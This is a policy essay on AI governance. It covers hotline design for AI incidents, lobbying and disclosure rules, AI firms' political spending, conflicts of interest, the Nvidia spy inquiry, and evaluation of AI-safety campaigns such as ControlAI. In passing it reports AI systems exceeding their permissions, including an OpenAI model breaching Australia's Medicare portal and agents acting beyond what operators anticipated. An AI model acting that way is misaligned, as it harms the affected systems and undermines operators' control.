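The nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow avoids part of this problem. The two governments set it up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It carried text, and each side wrote in its own language, so leaders had time to think and nobody had to translate under pressure. Operators tested it every hour. In 1971 the two countries also promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon, which made it clear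 when they had to report.

Cyber incidents are harder to handle this way because they happen constantly and it is often unclear who caused them. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on three communication links for such incidents: their technical emergency teams would exchange warnings, their nuclear risk centres would carry formal messages, and senior White House and Kremlin security officials would have a direct telephone line. The Obama administration used the nuclear centres' link in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the US election. Russia received the message, but a hotline could not establish who was responsible or make Russia stop.

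AI incidents look more like the cyber cases, since private companies own the systems and investigators may need weeks to establish what happened. But the nuclear line's habits would suit them well. For the US-China channel, that suggests the following design:

- Each government names a duty office that is open day and night, with the national cyber emergency team as a backup.
- Messages are in writing, and each side uses its own language.
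- The receiving office confirms within an hour that a message has arrived. This commits it to nothing, so it does not need a minister's permission.
- A short list of events triggers a warning, such as an agent from one country entering a government or hospital system in the other.
- A warning is not an admission of legal fault.
- The offices exchange a test message every day and hold a joint exercise at least once a year, with an AI company taking part.

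Beijing could still order its duty office to ignore a real warning. But if the office had confirmed a test message every day for a year, Washington would at least know that the silence was deliberate. Daily tests could begin before the two governments agree on what counts as an incident.

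## Lobbying rules, conflicts of interest and the public record

Incident laws require a company to report what its model did, but not what the company later asks a government to do about it. The public depends on lobbying and foreign-contact rules to learn about those requests. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with paid lobbyists in mind, so the rules work badly when a chief executive calls the president directly.

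### United States

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies that employ lobbyists report to Congress every quarter. They disclose their lobbying spending, the names of their lobbyists, the bills and subjects discussed, and the agencies and houses of Congress contacted. They don't have to name the officials they met, give dates or state what they wanted. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who speaks to the president every week can therefore be well below the 20% threshold.

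Companies that list the same lobbying subject can also want opposite things, which the subject heading doesn't show. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls in the third quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Anthropic has publicly argued for tighter limits on chip sales to China, and Nvidia for looser ones.

The legal definition of lobbying is narrow too. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) noted that the Frontier Model Forum existed specifically to engage with governments on AI policy but did not plan to lobby. Both can be true because answering an official's specific question does not count as a lobbying contact.

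The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 applies to people who do political or publicity work in the US at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, company or other foreign principal. They must register with the Justice Department and file much fuller reports than ordinary lobbyists do. A scholar who meets Chinese experts and then tells the State Department what he thinks normally does not have to register. If his hosts asked him to press Congress for looser chip controls and he agreed, he might have to register, even if nobody paid him. In February 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to limit criminal charges to conduct that resembles traditional espionage, so a careless failure to register is less likely to be prosecuted.

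Critics of unofficial diplomacy often cite the Logan Act of 1799. The act makes it a crime for a US citizen to deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States, or to defeat American policy. Prosecutors have indicted two people under it, in 1803 and 1852, and convicted neither. A Track 2 participant who speaks only for himself and negotiates nothing runs very little risk under the act.

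### Britain and the European Union

British departments publish quarterly lists of the meetings their ministers and most senior officials hold with outside organisations. Each entry gives the date, the organisation's name and a few words about the purpose. Political advisers, who often decide what a minister reads, have to list little beyond their meetings with senior media figures.

A separate British register covers consultant lobbyists, who contact ministers or permanent secretaries for paying clients. It doesn't cover companies' own staff, so OpenAI does not have to register George Osborne, who works for it. Since July 2025, people who do political work in Britain at the direction of a foreign state have had to register under the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme. A stricter tier covers almost any activity for certain states, initially Russia and Iran but not China. An American lab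 that lobbies for itself falls outside the scheme, but its position would be less clear if the US government told it what to say to British ministers about testing.

In Brussels, commissioners and their senior staff should not meet lobbyists who are not on the EU's Transparency Register. Organisations on the register declare which laws they track and estimate their annual spending. Since January 2025 the Commission's managers have also had to disclose their meetings with lobbyists and publish the minutes. This is the fullest of the three systems, but it does not cover national governments, which decided their positions on the AI Act under their own, often weaker, lobbying rules.

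### Export controls and competition law

US law treats explaining controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the United States. Published information is exempt, which is another reason for unofficial groups to work from public papers.

Competition law matters most to labs that want to slow down together. American, European and British law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, and a joint promise to delay new models could break that rule. A lab may pause on its own, and rivals may jointly ask a government for a law requiring all of them to pause. Rivals can also usually agree on safety standards. In the United States, the president can sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims.

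OpenAI lobbied that summer for antitrust protection for competitors that share information, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Labs need to warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models, but the protection should be narrow because executives at a safety meeting could also discuss prices or launch dates.

### One meeting in the British records

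Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, dined with Sam Altman in March and April 2025, and his department listed both dinners. In July the two men signed a published memorandum on using AI in public services. A month later the *Guardian* reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Kyle and Altman had discussed giving everyone in Britain the paid version of ChatGPT, at a cost of up to £2 billion. The sources said Kyle had never taken the idea very seriously.

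| Question | Where a reader can look | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Did they meet? | The department's list, some months later | Most messages and chance encounters |
| What did they discuss? | A few words in the same list | What Altman asked for and how Kyle answered |
| What had officials advised? | A freedom of information request for the briefing note | Advice on unfinished policy and commercial secrets, which the department may withhold |
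| What followed? | The memorandum, contract notices and Hansard | Whether the dinner made any difference |
| What is the company's version? | Interviews and press statements | Everything else, since OpenAI has no duty to publish |

Under the Ministerial Code, a minister who ends up discussing official business socially, with no official present, should report anything significant to the department afterwards. The public sees that report only if someone requests it and the department agrees to release it. The official list showed the dinners but not the £2 billion idea, which a newspaper reported from sources its readers could not check.

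### What the companies spend

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record. These figures total $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. Nvidia used a tax-law definition of lobbying, so its figure is not strictly comparable with the other two.

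Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and reported at least $50,000 for the third quarter of that year, about a fortieth of its latest figure. Older technology companies still have larger lobbying operations. Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, and that Alphabet and Meta accounted for 174 of them. Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns on money in politics, counted $41.8 million in lobbying spending from January to June by 11 large technology companies and their trade associations.

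Campaign spending is much larger. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Two rival networks, each built around one or more super PACs, dominated AI-related campaign spending in the 2026 midterms.

| Network | Raised | Main donors | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million | Greg Brockman of OpenAI; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; others | Lighter, national rules |
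| Public First | $80 million through Public First Action | Anthropic, which gave about half | More government oversight |

The totals come from federal election records, as reported in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic's share is about 19 times its lobbying bill for the third quarter, so lobbying filings alone leave out most of its political spending. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money must not go towards elections. That condition restricts the direct use of the money, but it may free other donations for campaign use.

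Sledge found that the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and lost in June. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. The records are also less complete than they look. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. The network did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

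### Comparing private and public messages

An executive who profits from AI, and perhaps from rules that hurt smaller rivals, may still be right about the danger. A minister can ask what the executive would gain if she agreed to his requests, and whether he makes the same requests in public. She has more reason to trust a request that would cost him money.

Documents from Brussels allow the clearest comparison between an AI company's private lobbying and its public statements. *Time* magazine obtained them from the European Commission under freedom of information rules and published them in June 2023. In one of them, a September 2022 paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its best-known language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. A high-risk label would have brought much heavier duties under the AI Act. Eight months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate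 to require licences for the most powerful models. In response to the *Time* report, OpenAI said that European policymakers had requested its comments, that the draft law had changed a lot since, and that it supported the EU's aim of safe AI.

The documents show that OpenAI wanted lighter treatment for its existing product. They don't prove that Altman was insincere in the Senate, because GPT-3 was far weaker than the systems he proposed to license. A company can consistently want strict rules for future models and light ones for what it already sells. But that position suits OpenAI's business very well, and a senator who heard only the testimony would not have known about the lighter treatment it wanted.

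In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt start-ups. Dario Amodei answered that the California safety law Anthropic had supported largely spares companies with annual revenue below $500 million. His answer is convincing on start-ups, but Anthropic still gains something from such laws, since it already does much of what they require and can present itself as the careful company.

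When New York's governor signed Bores's law in December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for it while asking for a federal law, according to the *New York Times*. Brockman, OpenAI's president, then helped pay for the campaign against Bores. He gave his own money, so OpenAI did not contradict itself, but a legislator considering a similar bill will probably remember the campaign better than the company's statement.

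The networks' aims for federal law are easier to establish. Leading the Future says it supports sensible rules on children and privacy. Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's* reports that the group's affiliated non-profit has urged Congress to adopt a White House plan from March 2026 that would override state AI laws. Voters heard less about these aims. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

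### Campaigners, think tanks and officials

Campaign groups need donors, and a frightening threat attracts donations. Some of their funders also own stakes in AI labs. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives to many AI safety groups, led an early investment in Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, a large funder, was another early investor. In 2023 *Politico* reported that his foundation had paid, through the Horizon Institute, for fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Horizon said it did not push a policy agenda. Brookings, which runs unofficial talks with China, has taken money from Google, Meta and Microsoft and says donors do not influence its findings.

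During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI investigated its critics' funding by sending non-profit groups subpoenas (legal demands for documents) that asked, among other things, about their links to him. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reports that OpenAI had subpoenaed more groups than people first realised. Some recipients called this intimidation, while OpenAI said it wanted to know who was behind the groups. It's fair to ask that of anyone who lobbies, but if every group had to publish its donors, the answer would be public without a large company's lawyers choosing the targets.

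Campaigners also bargain in private. Late in 2025, two policy writers urged AI safety groups to accept a deal that paired a federal law on frontier AI with wider limits on state rules, even if that meant abandoning allies who cared more about children or jobs. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, objected that the deal would make safety groups look "conniving and in bed with industry". A minister who meets one of these groups should ask which of its other aims it would give up.

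Moves between government and the labs create less visible conflicts, because an official may treat a future employer kindly before anyone has offered him a job. Rishi Sunak hosted Amodei in Downing Street in 2023 and became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, with the fees going to charity. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs barred him from lobbying the government for two years after he left office, until July 2026. People who move from the labs into government bring scarce knowledge with them. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of safety at the American testing institute in 2024.

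Officials' investments are a more direct problem. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that Sacks still held hundreds of AI-linked investments while he shaped federal policy. Government lawyers had given him ethics waivers, and his spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest. The Straits Times reported in *Trump's close ties to Nvidia's Huang scrutinised after foreign intelligence concerns* that Trump has disclosed buying up to $1.6 million of Nvidia stock and selling up to $1 million in the summer of 2026. The White House said outside institutions managed his portfolio independently. The main US conflict-of-interest law does not apply to presidents.

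### The Huang inquiry

An executive who is close to a leader is also a valuable target for spies. Nvidia's Jensen Huang joined Trump on Air Force One for the Beijing summit in May 2026. He had been in a relationship with Alice Huang, no relation, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. That spring, US officials received a memo with intelligence that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her, according to *New York Times* reporting relayed in The News International's *How one executive's alleged exposure to foreign intelligence tests America's AI chip*. The officials reportedly thought the aim was to learn about Jensen Huang and Nvidia's chips, and perhaps to get the company to push for wider sales in China.

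Nvidia announced an inquiry on 8 November. Its independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and a law firm to run it, according to Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal*. Huang resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump had publicly supported him. It said it had heard from senior US officials and saw no national security risk. The investigation was still running, IBTimes UK reported in *'No National Security Risk'*.

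Most of the central claims remain allegations. Reuters' *US Justice Department has not concluded Alice Huang was Chinese spy* gives the department's position in mid-November. *Nvidia fallout casts a long shadow over Trump-Xi meeting in China* (Rogers, 2026) covers what Trump was told. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) covers Huang's first testimony to Congress.

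| Claim | Status | Denial or reply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice Huang spied for China | US intelligence officials reportedly believe so; the Justice Department had reached no conclusion | Beijing denies it; reporters could not reach her | Reuters |
| Jensen Huang knew | No public evidence; officials reportedly thought he did not | He testified that he did not believe she was a spy | The News International; WXXI News |
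| Nvidia lost secrets | No public evidence | The board said it had no reason to believe so | Outlook India |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Under criminal investigation | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing | WXXI News |
| Trump knew in May | Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, reportedly told him on the way to China | Trump does not recall a briefing | Rogers |

Jensen Huang answered questions for nearly 12 hours in a closed House session on 1 December. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat present, said Huang had admitted leaving his phone and other devices in a room with Alice Huang, though he had no reason to think she had touched them. Jensen Huang also testified that he had never received a defensive briefing, a government warning that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting someone. The next day Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, testified that Alice Huang had asked for a job in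 government relations while Jensen Huang was in China with Trump. This is Meeks's account, as reported in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia declined to comment.

If the reports about the memo and Rubio are right, the government suspected that somebody close to an executive worked for the other side, yet let him travel with the president without warning him. It may have wanted to protect a source, but it could have left him out of the delegation. People with a US security clearance must report close foreign contacts, while executives without one do not have to. The White House could close this gap by requiring anyone who joins the delegation to get a defensive briefing, provide a confidential list of close foreign contacts and use a clean phone on the trip.

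Huang had also routinely deleted his messages, including those he exchanged with Trump, and promised to keep future ones. American law requires presidents to preserve their official records, so Trump's copies may survive. Without them, nobody can check what the two men wrote about chip exports. In April 2025 the administration dropped planned limits on some Nvidia chips after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. The timing looks bad but doesn't prove that the dinner changed the decision, and Huang had also argued for such sales in public.

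### Capture and expertise

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how this could happen in AI. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. These are opinions from a small sample, but they suggest a log of lobbying meetings would miss an important part of companies' influence. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the labs lobby as much to deter regulation as to win government support, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

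Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, has said that "all the money" is on the side of no regulation, according to Infobae. That is an exaggeration, since Anthropic has donated to Public First, though his side does have less money. A better reply from the industry's defenders is that officials cannot write sensible rules for systems they do not understand, and that the labs understand them best. A government that refused to meet the labs would have to rely on press reports to learn about new dangers.

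Officials need AI companies' knowledge more than their advice on legislation, and they can ask for the two separately. In a technical session, government scientists could question the engineers who tested a model, with no lobbyist present. The company could argue about the law at another meeting, with its opponents invited to respond. The company would still have some influence over the technical session, because its engineers choose what to test and how to describe it, so the government also needs its own testers.

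### Remedies

Better meeting logs would cost little, and other countries already have them. Every month, Canadian lobbyists report their arranged conversations with senior officials, giving the date, the subject and the official's name. Ireland also requires companies to state the result they wanted, and it counts their own staff as lobbyists. If Britain had adopted both countries' rules, the public could have learned within weeks what Altman hoped to get from Kyle. Governments would need an exception for security warnings, since publishing a sudden run of meetings between a lab and a cyber agency might alert attackers.

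An independent expert who attends the meeting can challenge a claim in front of the minister. This probably helps most when an executive says that a safeguard is technically impossible. The expert should see the company's evidence beforehand and declare past employers, grants and shares. Disclosure makes more sense than banning experts with any link to a lab, because a ban would exclude many of the people who know the subject.

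Minutes can still be useful when they are published late. The House committees questioned Huang in private and released the transcript three days later, according to ABC News' *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's closed-door testimony released* (2026). Until then, reporters had depended largely on what lawmakers chose to tell them. A minister's meeting needs a longer delay, but Britain's normal 20 years for government records is too long to be useful for AI. A one-year delay would let most negotiations finish, and officials could still redact trade secrets and details of unpatched security flaws.

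A duty to publish minutes would probably lead people to say less in minuted meetings and more by phone. It should therefore come with a duty to log calls and keep messages about official business, including messages on private phones and in apps that delete them automatically.

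## Judging whether the engagement changed policy

Meeting logs and minutes can show that a campaigner met a minister, but not whether the minister changed any decision as a result. One hard case is Andy Burnham's warning to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November 2026, when he said AI was near a tipping point, announced a Cabinet committee on the subject and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the 2027 G20 summit.

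### Why influence is hard to show

ControlAI could claim some credit for Burnham's announcement. It had briefed the prime minister's office, and on 11 September it published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* mentions other influences, namely a briefing from AISI and calls with Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before the hearing.

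Events were pushing Burnham the same way. The Bank of England had warned about frontier AI a week earlier, and Britain's cyber security centre had told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its infrastructure within two years. A cyber attack had just forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Other campaigners were active too, including PauseAI UK, which said in *One year of PauseAI UK* that its protests had been roughly doubling in size every seven months.

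Dates can rule out some explanations. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on 12 October that Burnham had made AI a central focus of the G20 presidency. The calls to Amodei and Hassabis in late November therefore can't have prompted the plan, though they may have strengthened the warning. The September letter came early enough to have influenced the plan, but Burnham may already have had the idea.

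The people involved also have reasons to misstate their influence. In a post about ControlAI's first year, Andrea (2026) wrote that the group's work "led to" hearings in the Canadian Parliament and had "proven" that its approach works. The same post invites donors to get in touch. Ministers usually have the opposite incentive, since they would rather say they followed the evidence than that a lobby group persuaded them.

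### A scale of results

It helps to ask how far an engagement got before asking who deserves the credit.

| Result | Evidence it needs | How it can mislead | British example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meeting | An official list, or confirmation from both sides | The person who attended may have no say in the decision | ControlAI's briefing of the prime minister's office |
| A public statement | A dated text, and the speaker's earlier views | The speaker may have agreed all along | 125 signatures on ControlAI's statement |
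| A written commitment | A text that says who will do what, and by when | The next minister may drop it | Labour's 2024 promise of binding regulation |
| A rule or budget | A law in force, or proof that the money is new | Nobody may enforce the law or spend the money | £120 million more for AISI |
| A change in what labs do | Records from before and after, which an outsider has checked | The lab may have planned the change anyway | AISI's renewed access to new models in October 2026 |

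Results at the same level can differ in value. mySociety's *New to TheyWorkForYou* describes open letters as an important signal because many come from government MPs who want to change their own government's position. Signatures on early day motions, a kind of parliamentary petition for MPs, have fallen by almost half. A Labour MP who signs a letter to a Labour prime minister therefore probably tells us more than an opposition MP who signs a motion.

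The £120 million for AISI came from the autumn 2026 Budget, according to Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. Budget money is a much firmer result than a speech. But a flaw in widely used software had recently taken 32 government services offline, so the Treasury had a strong reason to spend the money even without pressure from campaigners.

The top level is the hardest to prove because AI companies control most of the records. The study of the 2023 White House commitments, for example, could score companies only on what they had published.

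Campaigns are easier to judge when campaigners define success beforehand. In July 2026, Luciana Berger told Ahmed that she wanted serious investment in British AI, guardrails, and formal recognition of superintelligent AI as a national and global security threat. The Budget has since added £60 million to a fund for British AI firms, and Burnham has proposed guardrails. He has also given a warning to a committee, but that isn't formal recognition, so the campaign has met her criteria only partially at most.

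### Tracing a phrase

Investigators can test a claim of influence by tracing a distinctive phrase from a briefing to an official text. They find the phrase's earliest dated use, look for intermediate drafts, and check whether the official who wrote the final text had seen the briefing.

ControlAI's statement calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A supporter repeated this phrase word for word in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), so it spread from the campaign to its supporters. Someone who found similar words in a Labour policy document might conclude that ControlAI had influenced the party as well.

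Labour promised to regulate AI before ControlAI began its outreach to parliamentarians, so the outreach cannot have caused the promise. The party's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill*. ControlAI's outreach began in December 2024, and its statement openly asks the government to keep the promise.

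Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI wrote, contains a better phrase to trace. It defines superintelligence partly by its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Two drafters are unlikely to choose those words independently, so their appearance in a government bill would be strong evidence of influence. Burnham's principle that humans must keep control of AI is too common to trace; Xi Jinping, for example, had said much the same eleven days earlier.

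A successful trace shows where words came from, but not that they changed policy. For example, ControlAI's words reached Parliament in a bill the government opposes. Tracing also misses cases where a briefing persuades a minister who then puts the idea in her own words.

### Comparing the outcome with what would have happened anyway

The other method is to estimate what the government would have done without the engagement. The estimate is most reliable if somebody wrote down a forecast beforehand, since almost any decision looks inevitable afterwards.

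Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* provides a baseline for a British frontier AI bill. It described a bill the government was then drafting, which, according to media reports, would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn what is now AISI into a more independent body. A reasonable forecaster would have expected some version of the bill to reach Parliament, but none had by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Supporters of binding rules therefore achieved less than that forecast during the period when ControlAI was collecting signatures.

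The campaign may still have had an effect, because without it ministers might have dropped the subject entirely. Australia, which ControlAI doesn't list among the countries where it works, plans an AI safety law in 2027 after OpenAI's model breached its Medicare portal. That suggests incidents can prompt a government to act without ControlAI's briefings, although Australia has its own campaigners.

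An analyst can also put rough numbers on a claim of influence. Suppose she thinks AISI had a 70% chance of getting its £120 million without any briefings and an 80% chance with them. By her estimate, the briefings added ten percentage points, or about £12 million on average. Both percentages are guesses, but writing them down stops a campaign from claiming credit for the whole sum and lets other people argue with the estimate.

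### The evaluation of ControlAI

The most detailed evaluation of lobbying on AI risk is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some of ControlAI's staff helped found. They took their data on ControlAI's campaign from its own report, website and staff, and let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose all this, but the evaluation is still close to a self-assessment.

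They counted 125 signatories in the 16 months to 5 May 2026, or about 94 a year. About three full-time staff briefed parliamentarians, which gives roughly 31 signatories per staff member per year. They then chose eight other British campaigns that differed in method, size and subject. The rates below for those campaigns are calculated from the totals, durations and staff numbers in the post.

| Campaign | What it counted | Per year | Per advocate per year |
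|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 94 | 31 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 MPs | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 45 | 22–45 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs on an early day motion | 118 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 signatories of open letters | 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 MPs at its peak | 9 | 2–3 |
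| Results UK, on international development | 375 members of parliamentary groups | 9 | 1–2 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors in two months | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | Not comparable | Not comparable |

ControlAI recruited quickly for a small group with no contacts in Parliament. It is much less certain that it was the most efficient campaign, because Zero Hour's efficiency range includes ControlAI's figure and extends above it. The post also claims that ControlAI had fewer resources than any comparable campaign, which is hard to reconcile with the post's own figures of one or two parliamentary staff for Zero Hour and no outside staff for the Net Zero Scrutiny Group.

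The comparison also depends on who counts as a parliamentarian. Thirty-two of ControlAI's 125 supporters sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. Without them, the rate falls to about 70 supporters a year, or 23 per advocate. Only about half of the other 93 are MPs, so ControlAI recruited some 35 MPs a year, while the People's Pledge recruited 87. But ControlAI was asking for support on a much less familiar subject, since Britain already had a large Eurosceptic movement when the People's Pledge began.

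lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that signatures are not policy, and that some parliamentarians might have reached the same view without a briefing. They nevertheless conclude that giving ControlAI more money is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. Their comparison can't support this, since it measures signatures per member of staff. To support the conclusion, they would need to show what each campaign cost and how much its signatures changed the chance of a law.

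The Big Ask is a more useful standard for policy. Its bill appeared in the government's legislative programme 18 months after the campaign began, and became the Climate Change Act in 2008. After 16 months, ControlAI had two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment that Sobel drafted with its help. That is a respectable start, but well short of a government bill.

### The record in Parliament

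The government later rejected the main idea in Sobel's amendment, an emergency "kill switch" for AI models and data centres. It also said his bill to ban superintelligence was not the right approach. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November, but without government support it had little chance of becoming law. The September letter backing the bill had notable signatories, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

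Ministers have preferred to regulate AI where people use it, which leaves the development of frontier models mostly outside the rules. Narayan told MPs that the government was ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The AI legislation Kendall announced in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* was for an "AI Growth Lab" where companies could test products, as part of a bill to promote growth.

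The incidents of summer 2026 changed the government's tone more than its plans. On 7 September, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that AI agents had acted in ways their operators did not anticipate, but his list of government actions did not include a frontier AI bill. A month later, Breese reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go. Narayan then promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary", which leaves a bill possible but does not commit the government to one.

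Burnham's four guardrails in November cover much of what a frontier AI law might contain, including incident reporting and independent checks on developers. But he wants international agreement on them, and for now he is asking companies to cooperate. ControlAI and its allies have obtained public statements from parliamentarians and may have contributed to the G20 plan, but they have not obtained a binding rule on frontier AI, which their statement asks for.

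### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Supporters of unofficial talks often cite the Cold War as proof that experts can change what rival governments do. The Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where they began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides, and a smaller Soviet-American study group met alongside them. The treaty most often linked to these talks is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their defences against each other's missiles.

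American experts first had to make the case for giving up missile defences. They argued that if one country could shoot down missiles, its rival would build more of them to get through, and that the defended country might be tempted to strike first in a crisis. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) writes that this reasoning was developed in the United States by an "epistemic community", meaning a network of experts with shared ideas about a problem and how to solve it. Its ideas then became American policy, spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the treaty.

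The chronology fits his argument. Jerome Wiesner attended a Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser weeks later. In 1964 two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented the case against missile defence at a Pugwash meeting in India. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected their case in 1967, but the Soviet government agreed a year later to discuss limits. The treaty that both governments signed includes the American experts' argument in its preamble, which describes limits on missile defence as "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms".

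Other explanations fit the same dates. The Soviet government announced that it was ready to talk days after the US Senate voted to continue funding a defence system, so Soviet leaders may have feared an expensive race against a richer country. The defences of the time were also unreliable, and many Americans did not want them near their cities. Both governments therefore had reasons unrelated to a scientific conference for accepting limits. Adler was writing just after the Soviet Union collapsed, before historians could read much of what its leaders had said in private.

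Adler says politicians had to select the experts' ideas before those ideas could spread, so he does not credit the experts alone. He also describes their community as several factions with common opponents. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial*, add that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support the experts' practices. Later events support this. Experts also backed US-Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, but many of those programmes faltered, according to *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

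The experts probably influenced the treaty by giving both governments a reason to see limits as safer, so when limits also became cheaper, leaders had an agreement ready to consider. Guest and colleagues likewise say only that expert networks "seem to have been helpful" in nuclear arms control.

A repeat would be harder with AI, even apart from the companies' control of the models. American and Soviet satellites could see large radars and launch sites, but from outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one doing ordinary work. The arms control experts quarrelled but shared a central idea, while AI scientists still disagree about whether loss of control is a serious danger. The ABM Treaty also came eight years after the paper in India, and AI systems will probably change beyond recognition in that time.

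Chinese experts' ties to their government have a precedent in Pugwash. Guest and colleagues note that Soviet participants were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. In Adler's account, the American experts had to persuade Washington before Moscow adopted their argument. The best evidence that an AI dialogue matters may therefore be that its participants later write policy at home, as Wiesner did.

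### Busy but failing

An engagement can fail for years while everyone involved stays busy. One sign of this is a series of statements that add nothing new. In October 2023, Britain's AI minister, Viscount Camrose, said the government must produce AI safety rules faster than it had passed its online safety law, according to PoliticsHome's *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill*. After Labour won power, Peter Kyle promised that a consultation on an AI bill would come "shortly", but it had not come more than a year later. In December 2025 an MP was still asking Narayan for a timeline (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

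Since then the promise has become vaguer, from "binding regulation" in 2024 to laws "wherever necessary" in 2026. Anyone can check for this by comparing a government's statements and marking each new date, duty or sum of money. Burnham's announcement does better than most on this test because it added a committee and a summit deadline, but it placed no new duty on any lab.

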